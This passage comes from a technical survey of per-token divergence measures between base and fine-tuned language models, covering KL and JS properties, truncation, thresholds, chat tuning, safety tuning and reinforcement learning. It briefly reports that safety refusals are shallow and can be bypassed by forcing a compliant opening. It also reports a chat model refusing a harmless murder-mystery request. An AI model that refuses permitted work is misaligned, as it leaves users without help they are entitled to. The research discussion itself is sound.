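| KL, base model first | 0.52 | 0.0002 | Tokens that have become improbable |
| JS | 0.165 | 0.00005 | Probability moving between likely tokens |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.01 | The amount of probability that moved |
| Log-ratio of the token that occurs | −0.59 ("Hello") or 5.99 ("Ahoy") | −0.02 ("big") or 0.02 ("large") | The token in the text |
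| Top-1 disagreement | No | Yes | Near-ties |
| Rank shift | 1, unshifted | 2, marginal | A change of first choice |
| Largest logit difference, constant removed | 5.99 ("Ahoy") | 0.02 ("large") | Relative change, even in very rare tokens |
| KL divided by the sum of entropies | 1.58 | 0.0001 | Disagreement between confident models |

Running each model once yields all of these measures, so there is little reason to compute only one. Positions where KL is high but both models have the same top token deserve a separate list, because comparing the models' greedy answers would never reveal them.

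### Why the direction of KL should match the text

KL has a property that decides which direction to use on which text. Let $P$ be the fine-tuned model's distribution over whole responses to a prompt and $Q$ the base model's. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* gives the proof that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\big],$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two models' next-token distributions after it. This is the chain rule. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over responses from $P$ gives the result. The important part is the subscript $x_{<t}\sim P$, which means that the first model in the KL must have written the preceding text.

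Suppose the fine-tuned model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10%, while the base model splits evenly. The KL at the opening word, with the fine-tuned model first, is 0.37. After "Yes" the two models agree completely, and after "No" their KL is 1. The KL between whole responses is then 0.37 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.47. A researcher who uses the base model's responses as the shared text will see "No" half the time and get 0.37 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.87. That figure gives "No" five times the weight it has in the fine-tuned model's responses, and it is not the KL between the two models' responses in either direction.

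The per-token KL should put the model that wrote the response first. Its sum over one sampled response is then an unbiased estimate of the KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses, and averaging these sums over many responses makes the estimate more precise. The opposite order still shows where the models disagree, but its sum does not estimate a KL over whole responses. *Features as Rewards*, described earlier, always puts the model that wrote the text first.

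The chain rule gives a total per response, but most papers report a mean per position. A model that writes long answers can have a low mean and a high total, so the two measures can rank a pair of fine-tuned models differently. The chain rule also assumes sampled text. A greedy answer is a single path, usually the most predictable one, and position A shows what it can miss. Scores along a greedy answer therefore do not estimate the KL between distributions of responses.

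On web text, which neither model wrote, the mean KL measures the models' average disagreement in contexts like those on web pages. It is a reasonable way to rank several fine-tuned models by how much they changed from the base model, or to see which topics changed most, but it does not limit how much the models' own responses differ. Averaging the log-ratio of the occurring token on web text instead measures how much better one model predicts that text than the other. This average can be close to zero even if the models disagree everywhere, as long as each is right equally often.

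JS has no equally simple rule. *Sparse but Critical* derives a version in which the token-level terms add up to the JS between whole responses, but each term is a skewed JS. It replaces the equal weights in the average with

$$\alpha = \frac{P(x_{<t})}{P(x_{<t}) + Q(x_{<t})},$$

which is the probability that the fine-tuned model wrote the text so far, if a coin toss chose the writer. The skew makes sense because JS measures how much a text reveals about which model wrote it. Once the opening words have settled the matter, $\alpha$ is close to 1 or 0 and later tokens have almost nothing left to reveal. Ordinary JS scores treat every position as if the question were still open. A hundred positions at 0.02 add up to 2, although the JS between two distributions over responses can never exceed 0.693. Researchers can average JS scores or count how many exceed a threshold, but the sum has no meaning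 for the response as a whole.

### The constant hidden in logit differences

The softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit at a position rises by the same amount, because the extra factor cancels in the division. Training therefore doesn't pin down the overall level of the logits. In terms of probabilities, a logit is $z_v = \log p(v) + C$, where $C = \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$ is the same for the whole vocabulary, and so

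$$\Delta(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{b(v)} + (C_{\text{tuned}} - C_{\text{base}}).$$

The term in brackets may be different at every position, and it says nothing about what the model will write.

At position A, suppose the constants are 10 for the base model and 12 for the fine-tuned one. The base logits are then 9.9, 7.6, 5.3 and 3.1, the fine-tuned logits are 11.3, 9.6, 7.3 and 11.1, and the differences are 1.4, 2.0, 2.0 and 8.0. Every difference is positive, including the one for "Hello", whose probability fell from 90% to 50%. Kocher and colleagues interpret a positive difference as the fine-tuned model giving the token more weight. This is true of the token's logit, but its probability may still have fallen.

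The constant doesn't matter when the differences are used only to rank tokens within a position. "Ahoy" comes first whatever the constant is. The simpler of Kocher and colleagues' two methods uses the differences this way, finding the tokens with the largest differences at each position and then counting how often each token makes the list.

Their other method uses the sizes of the differences. It builds a matrix with one row per position and one column per token, keeps only the largest positive differences in each row, sets the rest to zero, and looks for groups of tokens that tend to rise together. The constant does affect this method. Raising it by 2 adds 2 to every entry kept in the row, which gives that position more influence on the groups because the fitting minimizes squared error. With a constant of −6.5, even "Ahoy" would have a negative difference and the row would contain only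 zeros. The constant also affects any average of a token's logit difference over positions, and any threshold that applies to all positions. To check how much it matters for a given pair of models, one can compute $C_{\text{tuned}} - C_{\text{base}}$ from the same logits with one more line of code.

The first of three common remedies is to subtract log-probabilities instead of logits, which removes the constant exactly. At position A this gives −0.59, 0, 0 and 5.99, and each sign now matches the change in probability. However, when fine-tuning raises only one token's logit, the log-probabilities of all the other tokens fall. If that token goes from 50% to 99%, the others each fall by 3.9. These differences are correct, but they make it look as if fine-tuning had suppressed the rest of the vocabulary.

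Subtracting the mean difference over the vocabulary avoids this in most cases, but it gives equal weight to about 150,000 tokens, most of which have almost no chance of occurring. A few extreme values can also shift the mean. At position A the mean of the log-ratios is 1.35, so "Hi" and "Hey" would score −1.35 even though they did not change. Subtracting the median is more robust. In the example where one token went to 99%, it gives +4.6 for that token and 0 for the others.

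KL, JS, total variation, ranks and probabilities are all computed after the softmax or depend only on order, so the constant doesn't affect them.

### When part of the distribution is missing

All the formulas so far need probabilities for the full vocabulary, but commercial APIs usually return them only for the most probable tokens, such as the 20 that Kempf and colleagues used.

Adding up the KL terms for only the tokens that appear in both lists can give a negative number, which a true KL never is. Suppose an API returned three tokens per model at position A: "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey" for the base model, and "Hello", "Ahoy" and "Hi" for the fine-tuned model. The terms for the shared tokens, "Hello" and "Hi", add up to −0.29. The sum is negative because it leaves out "Ahoy", the one token that gained probability.

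A safer method merges everything outside the shared tokens into a single "other" token. This token has a probability of 41% under the fine-tuned model and 1% under the base model, and the resulting KL is 1.23. Merging tokens never raises the KL, so this is a lower bound on the true value of 2.11. The bound tends to be close when the two lists cover nearly all the probability. API users who want the entropy-adjusted score have to estimate the entropies from the same short lists, so both its numerator and denominator have errors.

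Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, chose to truncate the distributions although they had the full logits. They took the fine-tuned model's ten highest logits, looked up the same ten tokens in the pre-trained model, rescaled each set of ten to add up to 1, and computed the KL divergence between them. They did this because they wanted to compare factual answers, and a pre-trained model tends to give high probability to common filler words.

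This score is always defined, since both distributions cover the same tokens, but it can be zero at a position where the predictions changed a lot. For example, the base model might give 80% to a filler word that has dropped out of the fine-tuned model's top ten. If the two models agree on the relative odds of those ten tokens, the score is 0. This may be acceptable for closed-book question answering, which Ye and colleagues studied, but in a study of style the dropped filler word could be the main result.

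Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops all other tokens, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1. *Sparse but Critical* generated its benchmark answers with $p = 0.7$ and computed divergences on distributions cut in the same way, so that the scores would reflect what the sampler could produce. At position A, this cut leaves the base model with only "Hello", at 100%, and the fine-tuned model with "Hello" at 55% and "Ahoy" at 45%.

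The KL with the fine-tuned model first now divides 0.45 by zero, so it is infinite. Other positions would give a "not a number" value without raising an error, because computers do not treat zero times infinity as zero, and one such value makes the average of the whole map unusable. JS still works because the average distribution gives some probability to every token that either model kept. It is 0.187 on the truncated distributions and 0.165 on the full ones.

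This is one of three reasons that *Sparse but Critical*, published in March 2026, gives for choosing JS over KL. The others are that JS is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose, and that its upper limit prevents a few extreme positions from dominating an average. These are good reasons for a study that counts divergent positions across several models. In a study of what a model has newly learned to write, however, both properties are drawbacks. Because of the upper limit, JS hardly distinguishes a token that was rare in the base model from one that was nearly impossible.

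Top-p truncation can also turn a tiny difference into a large divergence. Suppose the base model gives two tokens 71% and 29%, and the fine-tuned model gives them 69% and 31%. The full JS is 0.0002. With a cut at 0.7, the base model keeps only its first token, because 71% exceeds the cut, while the fine-tuned model needs both. The truncated JS is 0.12, so the position counts as highly divergent under the threshold of 0.1 that *Sparse but Critical* uses. The score is right in a sense, since under these settings the base model would never choose the second token and the fine-tuned model would choose it 31% of the time. *Sparse but Critical* repeated the analysis with estimated full distributions and found the same general pattern, so its overall result does not depend on the cut. Still, someone reading individual dark tokens on a truncated map should check the full distributions for this effect.

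### Uncertain positions score higher

If fine-tuning raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the KL depends on the probability the base model gave that token. A token at 50% rises to 73%, for a KL of 0.11, while a token at 99.9% rises to 99.96%, for a KL of 0.0003, about 400 times smaller. A KL map therefore partly reflects how uncertain the base model's predictions were, and the same is true of maps of JS and total variation.

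Fine-tuning can also change only the model's confidence. Doubling every logit turns a 70/30 split into 84/16, with a KL of 0.06, but leaves the ranking the same. If a fine-tuned model is more confident overall, moderate scores will appear at every uncertain position in the text, which could look like many separate changes. Comparing KL with rank shift helps tell these cases apart.

The ratio that Kempf and colleagues used has a different weakness. When both models are nearly certain of the same token, their entropies are close to zero, so dividing a trivial KL by the sum of the entropies can give a large score. Suppose the base model gives a token 99.99% and the fine-tuned model gives it 99.9%, with the remainder on one other token. The KL with the fine-tuned model first is only 0.0014, but the score is 0.16. A position with a KL of 0.2 and entropies that add up to 6 has changed far more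 but scores 0.03. Requiring a minimum KL before dividing, or adding a small constant to the denominator, prevents near-certain positions from filling the top of the list.

Another approach is to leave the score as it is and report entropy next to it. *Sparse but Critical* splits the positions at a JS of 0.1 and plots both models' entropies for each group, which shows whether the base model was unsure at the divergent positions. With a control fine-tune, the researcher can also compare the two fine-tuned models only at positions where the base model had similar entropy.

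### Thresholds

When there are only two tokens, changing their probabilities from an even split to 90/10 gives a JS divergence of about 0.10, and so does changing them from 99/1 to 70/30. The threshold of 0.1 in *Sparse but Critical* thus selects positions where a substantial share of the probability moved.

The paper uses other thresholds in its cross-sampling experiments, in which one model writes and the other supplies the token at divergent positions. These ranged from 0.002 for one version of Mistral-Small-24B to 0.1 for one version of Qwen2.5-32B. Different thresholds may suit an experiment that tries to reproduce one model's accuracy with the other, but they mean that the percentage of divergent positions can't be compared between models. A result such as "4% of tokens are divergent" is only meaningful together with the measure, the threshold, the unit and the kind of text.

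Percentile thresholds, such as the highest-scoring 1% of positions, are convenient for choosing what to read. They can't show whether the model changed, because even the base model compared with itself has a highest 1%. To measure how much changed, the self-comparison described earlier gives a minimum threshold, and counts at several thresholds above it (for JS, perhaps 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) show whether a conclusion depends on the threshold. Percentiles should be computed over the pooled positions from all responses, because taking the top 1% within each response selects positions even from responses where nothing changed.

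For KL, the chain rule turns a per-token threshold into a limit on the divergence between whole responses. Suppose a mixed model takes its token from the fine-tuned model wherever the KL from the base model to the fine-tuned model exceeds $\varepsilon$, and from the base model everywhere else. *Sparse but Critical* shows that the KL from the mixed model's responses to the fine-tuned model's is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of positions where the mixed model uses the base model. With a threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 such positions, the limit is 10 nats. The actual KL is typically much lower for closely related models, because most of those positions have a KL far below the threshold. The corresponding limit for JS requires the skewed version, so it does not cover the ordinary JS thresholds in the paper's experiments.

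### Units and a scale for whole models

Some papers use logarithms to base 2 and report bits. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the KL of 2.11 at position A is 3.04 bits, the maximum JS of 0.693 nats is exactly 1 bit, and a JS threshold of 0.1 nats is 0.144 bits. SciPy's `jensenshannon` function returns the square root of the JS, so a JS of 0.1 appears as 0.32. PyTorch's `kl_div` expects the second distribution of the formula as its first argument, so a script written in the order of the formula computes the KL in the opposite direction. Checking that a script returns 2.11, 0.52 and 0.165 for position A catches both mistakes.

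Scores per token also depend on the tokenizer, because a tokenizer that splits text into more pieces spreads the same total over more positions. Dividing the total by the number of bytes of text removes this dependence. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used bits per byte to compare many pairs of models on the same 10,000 excerpts from the Pile, a pre-training corpus. They identified 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models from information developers had published on Hugging Face.

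| Comparison | Median KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| Model and its 8-bit quantized copy | 0.44 |
| Model and its 4-bit quantized copy | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

A typical fine-tuned model was less than half as far from its base as two random models of the same type were from each other, and about as far as an 8-bit copy is from its original. But the distances for the fine-tuned pairs varied widely, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so a few models were very far from their bases.

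Quantization and fine-tuning can produce similar total differences and still be distinguishable. Kishino and colleagues measured how 8-bit quantization changed each model's log-likelihood on every excerpt and compared these patterns between models. Within the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral types, the average cosine similarity was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 means the same pattern. An auditor could therefore estimate the effect of quantization on an unfamiliar fine-tune from other models of the same type.

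The scale doesn't transfer directly to a per-token map, because Kishino and colleagues compared the models on whole excerpts rather than computing a KL at each position. For each excerpt, they took the difference between the log-probabilities the two models gave it, then used half the variance of that difference across excerpts. For two similar distributions, this value is close to the KL, and the method also works for models with different tokenizers. But it gives the same value whichever model comes first, unlike KL, and it may be less accurate for models that differ a lot.

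The rows of the table are safer to compare with one another than with the mean of a map. At roughly four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token, more than ten times the per-position mean of at most 0.094 that Nikolić and colleagues found for the near-original copies of Qwen3.6, described earlier. Differences in models and compression methods could explain part of the gap, but the estimators differ too.

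The choice of excerpts also limits what the scale can measure. A second random sample from the Pile gave almost the same distances between training checkpoints of one small model, with a correlation of 0.99, but Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds of text. General text such as the Pile can miss changes in how a model answers users.

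## What divergent positions show after instruction tuning and other supervised training

In divergence maps of chat models, the opening words of an answer tend to be dark, words that state facts are mostly pale, and isolated dark words appear where the answer starts a list, adds a warning or changes direction. Lin and colleagues measured this pattern in 2023, and several later studies reuse their categories.

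### Chat tuning leaves most first choices unchanged

The test set had 1,000 prompts, of which 800 were ordinary requests and 200 were meant to draw out harmful answers. With Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of the answer tokens were unshifted (ranked first by the base model), 14.5% were marginal (ranked second or third) and 7.8% were shifted (ranked lower).

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Vicuna-7b, another fine-tune of Llama 2, and with Mistral-7b and its instruction-tuned version. Between 5% and 8% of positions were shifted in all three pairs. Llama-2-chat was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while the other two fine-tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on reinforcement learning.

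The most frequent shifted tokens were similar across the model pairs. They included "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", as well as parts of stock phrases, such as "Thank" in "Thank you for reaching out!" and "Rem", the first token of the "Remember" that begins a closing reminder. By contrast, in one answer about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions.

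The shift also shrank as the response went on. The average KL divergence fell, and the base model's average rank for the chat model's token dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token. The base model's average probability for that token kept rising and came close to 1 near the end.

Some of this decline would probably appear for any pair of models. Text usually becomes easier to predict as the context grows, and two models that are both nearly certain of the same next token can't disagree much. The set of answers also changes along the curve, since the average at position 300 includes only answers that are at least 300 tokens long. A control fine-tune, scored on the same text, would show how much of the decline is specific to chat tuning.

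### Is the change mostly one of style?

Lin and colleagues conclude that chat tuning mainly teaches a model to write in the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from pre-training. This is a version of the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which an earlier study proposed after getting good results from fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

Lin and colleagues also tested, without a divergence map, whether a prompt could replace tuning. They gave base models a prompt with a general instruction and three example exchanges written in an assistant's style, and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT rate the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74 with this prompt, and its chat version averaged 4.67. On 100 prompts, human judges rated the two equal 75% of the time and otherwise preferred the prompted base model about twice as often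 as the chat model. For everyday requests, then, a prompt can provide most of the benefit of tuning. Lin and colleagues add that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

The map is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it looks, partly because 7.8% of positions is about 20 tokens in a 250-token answer, and each of them can change what follows. Lin and colleagues give two cases in which tuning changed much more than tone. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7b-Instruct answered that it had not, while the prompted base model correctly gave the new name, Meta. When asked for a twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-70b-chat declined to "suggest or promote any harmful or illegal activities", while the prompted base model offered ten ideas.

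A map of either answer would probably show high divergence at "No" or "cannot" and low divergence at most other tokens, because a denial or a refusal is easy to continue once it has begun. The user would get an entirely different answer even though very few tokens diverged.

Lists of frequent tokens also favor stylistic words. Suppose 10,000 shifted positions consist of 20 stylistic words that occur 200 times each and 3,000 content words that occur twice each. The top of the list will contain only stylistic words, although 60% of the shifted positions are content words. Classifying a random sample of shifted positions by hand is fairer.

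Only the chat model's template included Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells the model to be respectful, to avoid harmful content and to explain why if a question makes no sense. Some of the shift at "However" and "cannot" may therefore come from these instructions rather than from training. A prompt can have a large effect. Llama-2-7b's safety rating rose from 1.57 to 4.29 when its prompt included similar instructions and the three examples, one of which was a polite refusal. Putting the same instructions in the base model's prompt, as ordinary text, would reduce this problem.

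As the pirate example showed, rank shift can miss large changes below the top-ranked token, so the 77.7% may include positions that tuning changed.

### Disagreement rises with the base model's uncertainty

*Nudging* studied how to predict where base and chat models disagree without running the large chat model. It compared Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b with their chat versions on 200 questions from each of three sets, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended requests. It called the shifted positions "alignment-related".

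It found that the best predictor of divergence was the probability the base model gives its first choice. For Llama-2-70b on the mathematics problems, when this probability was below 10%, the two models had different first choices more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions had a probability below 50%, but these included over 80% of the alignment-related positions.

Many positions where the base model is uncertain are not alignment-related. If 5% of positions were shifted, for example, then 4 or 5 of every 11 uncertain positions would be shifted. At the rest, the chat model still chose one of the base model's top three tokens.

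According to *Nudging*, divergence is linked to the base model's uncertainty because base models have not been trained on assistant-style data, and so are unsure where an assistant would use a stock phrase. That is plausible, but a simpler cause must also contribute. As with KL, a small change in the logits has more effect where the base model is unsure, so even a harmless fine-tune will reorder the candidate tokens mainly there.

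The paper also used the finding to steer the base model. The base model writes the answer, and whenever its top probability falls below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests), a much smaller chat model supplies the next word. The small model supplied about 10% of the final text. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over 11 benchmarks.

| Base model | Base model alone | Small chat model alone | Large chat model | Base model with inserted words |
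|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo-7b | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

Most of the inserted words were what Lin and colleagues call stylistic, but they changed the substance of the answers. In one problem, Doxa ate one slice of apple, her sister ate one more than she did, and her brother ate one more than the sister. Llama-2-70b alone computed 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With inserted words, the answer began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step", and the model went through the three people in turn and reached 6. The base model already had the ability to solve the problem, as the style hypothesis would predict, but didn't use it without the opening phrase.

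Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about divergent positions. The method inserts words where the base model is uncertain, whether or not the two models disagree there, and the small chat model determines when the response ends. The mathematics evaluations grade the last number in the response, so a base model that answers correctly and then generates another question can be marked wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from stopping in the right place. This is a reason to include the end-of-response marker in a map, since fine-tuning can greatly change the probability of that single token.

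The results for Llama 3 are the clearest evidence in the paper against a style-only account. Llama-3-70b with words from Llama-3-8b-instruct solved 68.5% of the GSM8K problems, while the small chat model solved 73.3% alone. The small model alone also did better on many of the other benchmarks. *Nudging* attributes this to Llama 3's post-training, which aimed to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as style. On a different mathematics benchmark, the small chat model scored 51.9% without examples, while the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 41.4% with them. The style hypothesis was based on models from 2023 and is a poor default for newer models whose developers train skills after pre-training.

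One benchmark asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. Llama-3-70b-instruct scored only 2.7% on it, but 94% when capitalization didn't count, because the model had learned to write the letters as capitals. A map would be dark at those letters, and a reader who looked only at the dark tokens and the score could easily conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the skill rather than changed the formatting.

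### Safety tuning and the first few tokens

The concentration of divergence at the start of the response matters most for refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reported that on harmful requests, the KL divergence between safety-tuned models and their base models is much higher at the first few response tokens than at later ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that such training is shallow, because a model that doesn't open its response with a refusal may go on to comply.

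As in the lock-picking example, the meaning of the later scores depends on whether the shared text is a refusal or a harmful answer. Only the scores on a harmful answer show how the model would behave if an attacker supplied the opening words, so a safety evaluation should include both kinds of text.

High per-token divergence at the start of a response doesn't mean that most of the total divergence is there. If the first five tokens have a mean KL of 2 nats, they contribute 10 nats. If the next 300 tokens have a mean of 0.05 nats, they contribute 15, even though they would look close to zero on a plot of mean KL by position.

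Later work suggests that the concentration of divergence depends on how developers train the model. In *SAVeR$^2$*, described earlier, divergence stayed high throughout the answers to safety prompts. A new style of refusal could also produce that result, so showing that the model is robust requires attacking it, for example by forcing a compliant opening and recording what the model writes next.

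### Training on facts and on specialist text

Chat tuning shifts stylistic tokens, as one would expect, since chat data mostly teach a way of answering. Training on other material shifts other tokens.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on short factual questions about places. They sorted the questions into five groups by how often the pre-trained model already completed the fact correctly, and trained separate models on each group with different amounts of data. Every group gave its best results with 240 examples. When Llama-3-8B trained on facts it had never completed correctly, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240.

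Ye and colleagues computed a KL divergence between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models at the first token of the answer, using only the fine-tuned model's ten highest logits. They tested on questions that the pre-trained model completed correctly more than 75% of the time. The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 examples to 240, then rose with larger sets. It rose most in the models trained on poorly known facts, and accuracy on the test questions fell as the divergence increased. They interpret this as forgetting caused by excessive updates to the weights.

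A further experiment supports part of that interpretation. Restoring the pre-trained values of the 20% of weights that had changed most raised the accuracy of the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts from 45% to 55%, so at least some of the change was an unwanted by-product of the training. Resetting 40% of the weights ruined several of the other models.

The link between divergence and lost accuracy comes partly from the choice of questions. When the pre-trained model already gets a fact right, a large change in the first token can hardly be an improvement, but when it gets the fact wrong, the same divergence could mean that fine-tuning taught it the answer. The study therefore shows that high divergence is a warning sign on known facts, not that it is bad in general. Because the study measures only one position per question, it also can't show whether fine-tuning changed how the answers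 are written.

Continual pre-training gives a model more raw text from one field instead of questions and answers. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose a form that limits damage to general abilities. Their method copies the layers that matter least for general text and trains the copies, with lower learning rates for the parts that general text relies on more. They sorted tokens into the same three categories as Lin and colleagues. With their method, 2.18% of tokens were shifted in medicine and 1.24% in mathematics. Ordinary training of all the weights shifted 5.61% in medicine.

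The shifted tokens were largely specialist terms, such as "prescription", "diagnosis" and "therapy" in medicine and "theorem" and "equation" in mathematics. This matches the LMdiff case study described earlier, in which the model trained on research papers mostly raised the probability of technical terms. Together with the chat results, this suggests that divergent positions reflect the content of the training data and that fine-tuning can change more than style.

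Zhang and colleagues take the low percentages of shifted tokens as a sign of precise learning with little disturbance elsewhere. But a model that had learned less would also have fewer shifted tokens, so the percentages need to be read with the benchmark results, which do show learning. On GSM8K, for example, the smallest model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 57.6% to 70.5%. It also kept its scores on two tests of general knowledge, whereas training all the weights lowered them. Evidently, a model can gain substantial skill when only 1% or 2% of tokens shift.

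The word lists also need a baseline. Medical text is full of medical words, so some of them would be among the shifted tokens even if shifts fell at random. The useful figure is the share of medical terms among shifted tokens divided by their share among all tokens. If medical terms make up 60% of the shifted tokens, this ratio is 4 when they make up 15% of the text, but only 1.2 when they make up 50%.

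### Reading a map of a chat model

In all of these studies, the meaning of a dark position depends on its type. Readers of a chat model's map should therefore sort the positions into template, opening, formatting and content, and look at each group separately. The template group contains the markers that the chat format adds, which the procedure described earlier already labels. The end-of-response marker should have its own line.

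The opening should end where the initial peak ends, which a plot of mean score by position usually shows. A fixed cut, such as the first five tokens, can also work if it is the same for every model in the comparison. Formatting includes line breaks, list numbers, headings, capitalization and linking words such as "Here" and "However". Content is everything else, and names, numbers and technical terms are the tokens to check first.

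The invented figures below are for one answer of 200 tokens and its end marker, scored with KL divergence.

| Group | Positions | Mean KL | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 5 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Formatting | 35 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Content | 160 | 0.025 | 4.0 |
| End marker | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 201 | 0.10 | 20.0 |

If the fine-tuned model has also learned a wrong drug dose, which adds 3 nats at one content position, the overall mean rises by only 15%, from 0.100 to 0.114. That increase could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between answers. The content mean rises by 75%, from 0.025 to 0.044. On the map, the dose is a single dark number in a pale sentence, and a reader can find it in seconds by listing the highest-scoring content positions.

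Some tokens belong to more than one group. "No" in the Facebook answer is both an opening word and the whole factual claim. "Cannot" is on Lin and colleagues' list of shifted tokens, and it also determines whether the user gets an answer. To classify such a position, the reader has to compare the token with the base model's top candidates there. If the base model preferred "Sure" where the chat model wrote "Great", the difference is stylistic, but if it preferred "Yes" where the chat model wrote "No", the difference is one of content, even though it falls on the first word of the response.

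Linking words need the same check. Replacing "But" with "However" doesn't change the meaning, but replacing a full stop with "However" adds a qualification that the base model would have left out. If the candidate tokens don't show whether the meaning changed, the reader can let the base model continue from each token and compare the results.

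## What divergent positions show after reinforcement learning

RLVR trains a model on its own answers, so a map of an RLVR-trained model shows which of its choices the training made more or less likely. *Sparse but Critical* is the most detailed study of such maps. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it, one trained with the SimpleRL recipe and one with the DAPO recipe.

Each trained model wrote 32 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. The researchers then ran both the base model and the trained model on those answers. In the table, a divergent position is one with a JS above 0.1.

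| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (base model: 8%) | 26% | 45% |
| Positions with a JS near zero | Over 98% | Over 83% |
| Base model's entropy at divergent positions | Mostly high | High and low |
| Trained model's first choice is in the base model's top three (divergent positions) | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Trained model's first choice had a base probability below 1% (divergent positions) | Almost never | About 5% |

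SimpleRL tripled accuracy while leaving more than 98% of positions almost unchanged. DAPO changed more positions and improved accuracy more. The same sparse pattern appeared on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also appeared in two other model pairs, Qwen3-8B with DAPO and Mistral-Small-24B with SimpleRL.

The exact figures of 83% and 98% depend on the study's top-p truncation, which cuts each distribution at 70%. If both models give the same token more than 70% probability, only that token remains in each distribution and the JS is exactly zero. A token that rises from 72% to 99% therefore scores zero, although its JS on a two-token vocabulary would be 0.09 without truncation. The check on estimated full distributions, described earlier, also found that most positions barely change.

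### Why the changes are sparse

The reward applies to a whole answer, not to particular tokens. GRPO, the algorithm on which DAPO builds, samples a group of answers to each problem, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training then applies an answer's weight to all its tokens, raising their probability if the answer is right and lowering it if the answer is wrong.

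The weights in a group add up to zero, so if all 16 answers begin with the same word, their effects on that word's probability cancel. Training gets a consistent signal only where the answers differ and one option leads to success more often.

The softmax also protects confident predictions. When training raises the log-probability of a token $v$, the push on the token's logit is proportional to

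$$\frac{\partial \log p(v)}{\partial z_v} = 1 - p(v).$$

In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient on a sampled token's logit scales with one minus the token's probability, which is 0.5 for a token at 50% and 0.001 for a token at 99.9%. Most tokens in a mathematical solution, such as the second half of a word or a number copied from the line above, are close to certain, so training has little direct effect on them. But all positions share the same weights, so a change made for one position can still affect others.

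Divergence scores are also less sensitive at high-confidence positions, so the map is sparse partly because of the text. The comparison with SFT below shows how much denser a map of the same base model can be.

### Where the divergent positions are

Average JS is highest at the start of the answer, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. *Sparse but Critical* links the early peak to the choice of approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. The study plots position as a fraction of the answer's length, so the 5% mark is 20 tokens into a 400-token answer but 400 tokens into an 8,000-token one. Both peaks remained when the study measured position as the distance in tokens from the prompt and from the final answer.

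The averages describe few individual answers well. High scores are scattered from start to finish in a single answer, and the range between percentiles at each position is wide. A reader who checked only the opening of an RLVR-trained model's answers would miss many of the changes.

Low-divergence positions mostly had low entropy in the base model. At divergent positions, SimpleRL mainly changed predictions where the base model was already unsure, while DAPO also overrode confident predictions, which takes a larger logit change for the same divergence. Moving two tokens from 50/50 to 90/10 requires a relative logit change of 2.2, while moving them from 99/1 to 70/30 requires 3.7, although both give a JS divergence of about 0.10.

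Divergent positions include common function words, terms used in reasoning and fragments of equations. Low-divergence positions contain mostly numerals, operators and other structural parts of mathematical expressions. The model's arithmetic notation therefore looks much the same after training, and more of the change is in the wording that connects the steps.

Lists of the most frequent words at divergent positions can mislead here, as they can for chat models. "The" is among those words, yet divergence is low in the great majority of its occurrences. The important factor is which other words are plausible at that point. After "Now consider", "a" or "what" may be plausible alternatives to "the", and each could lead to a different next step, whereas after "the sum of" there may be no serious alternative.

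### Mostly a reordering of likely candidates

At divergent positions, the trained model's first choice was usually a token that the base model already ranked highly. In about 30% of cases, it was also the base model's first choice. Such positions can still count as divergent because the model's confidence changed, as when a 60/40 split between two tokens becomes 99/1 (a JS divergence of 0.14).

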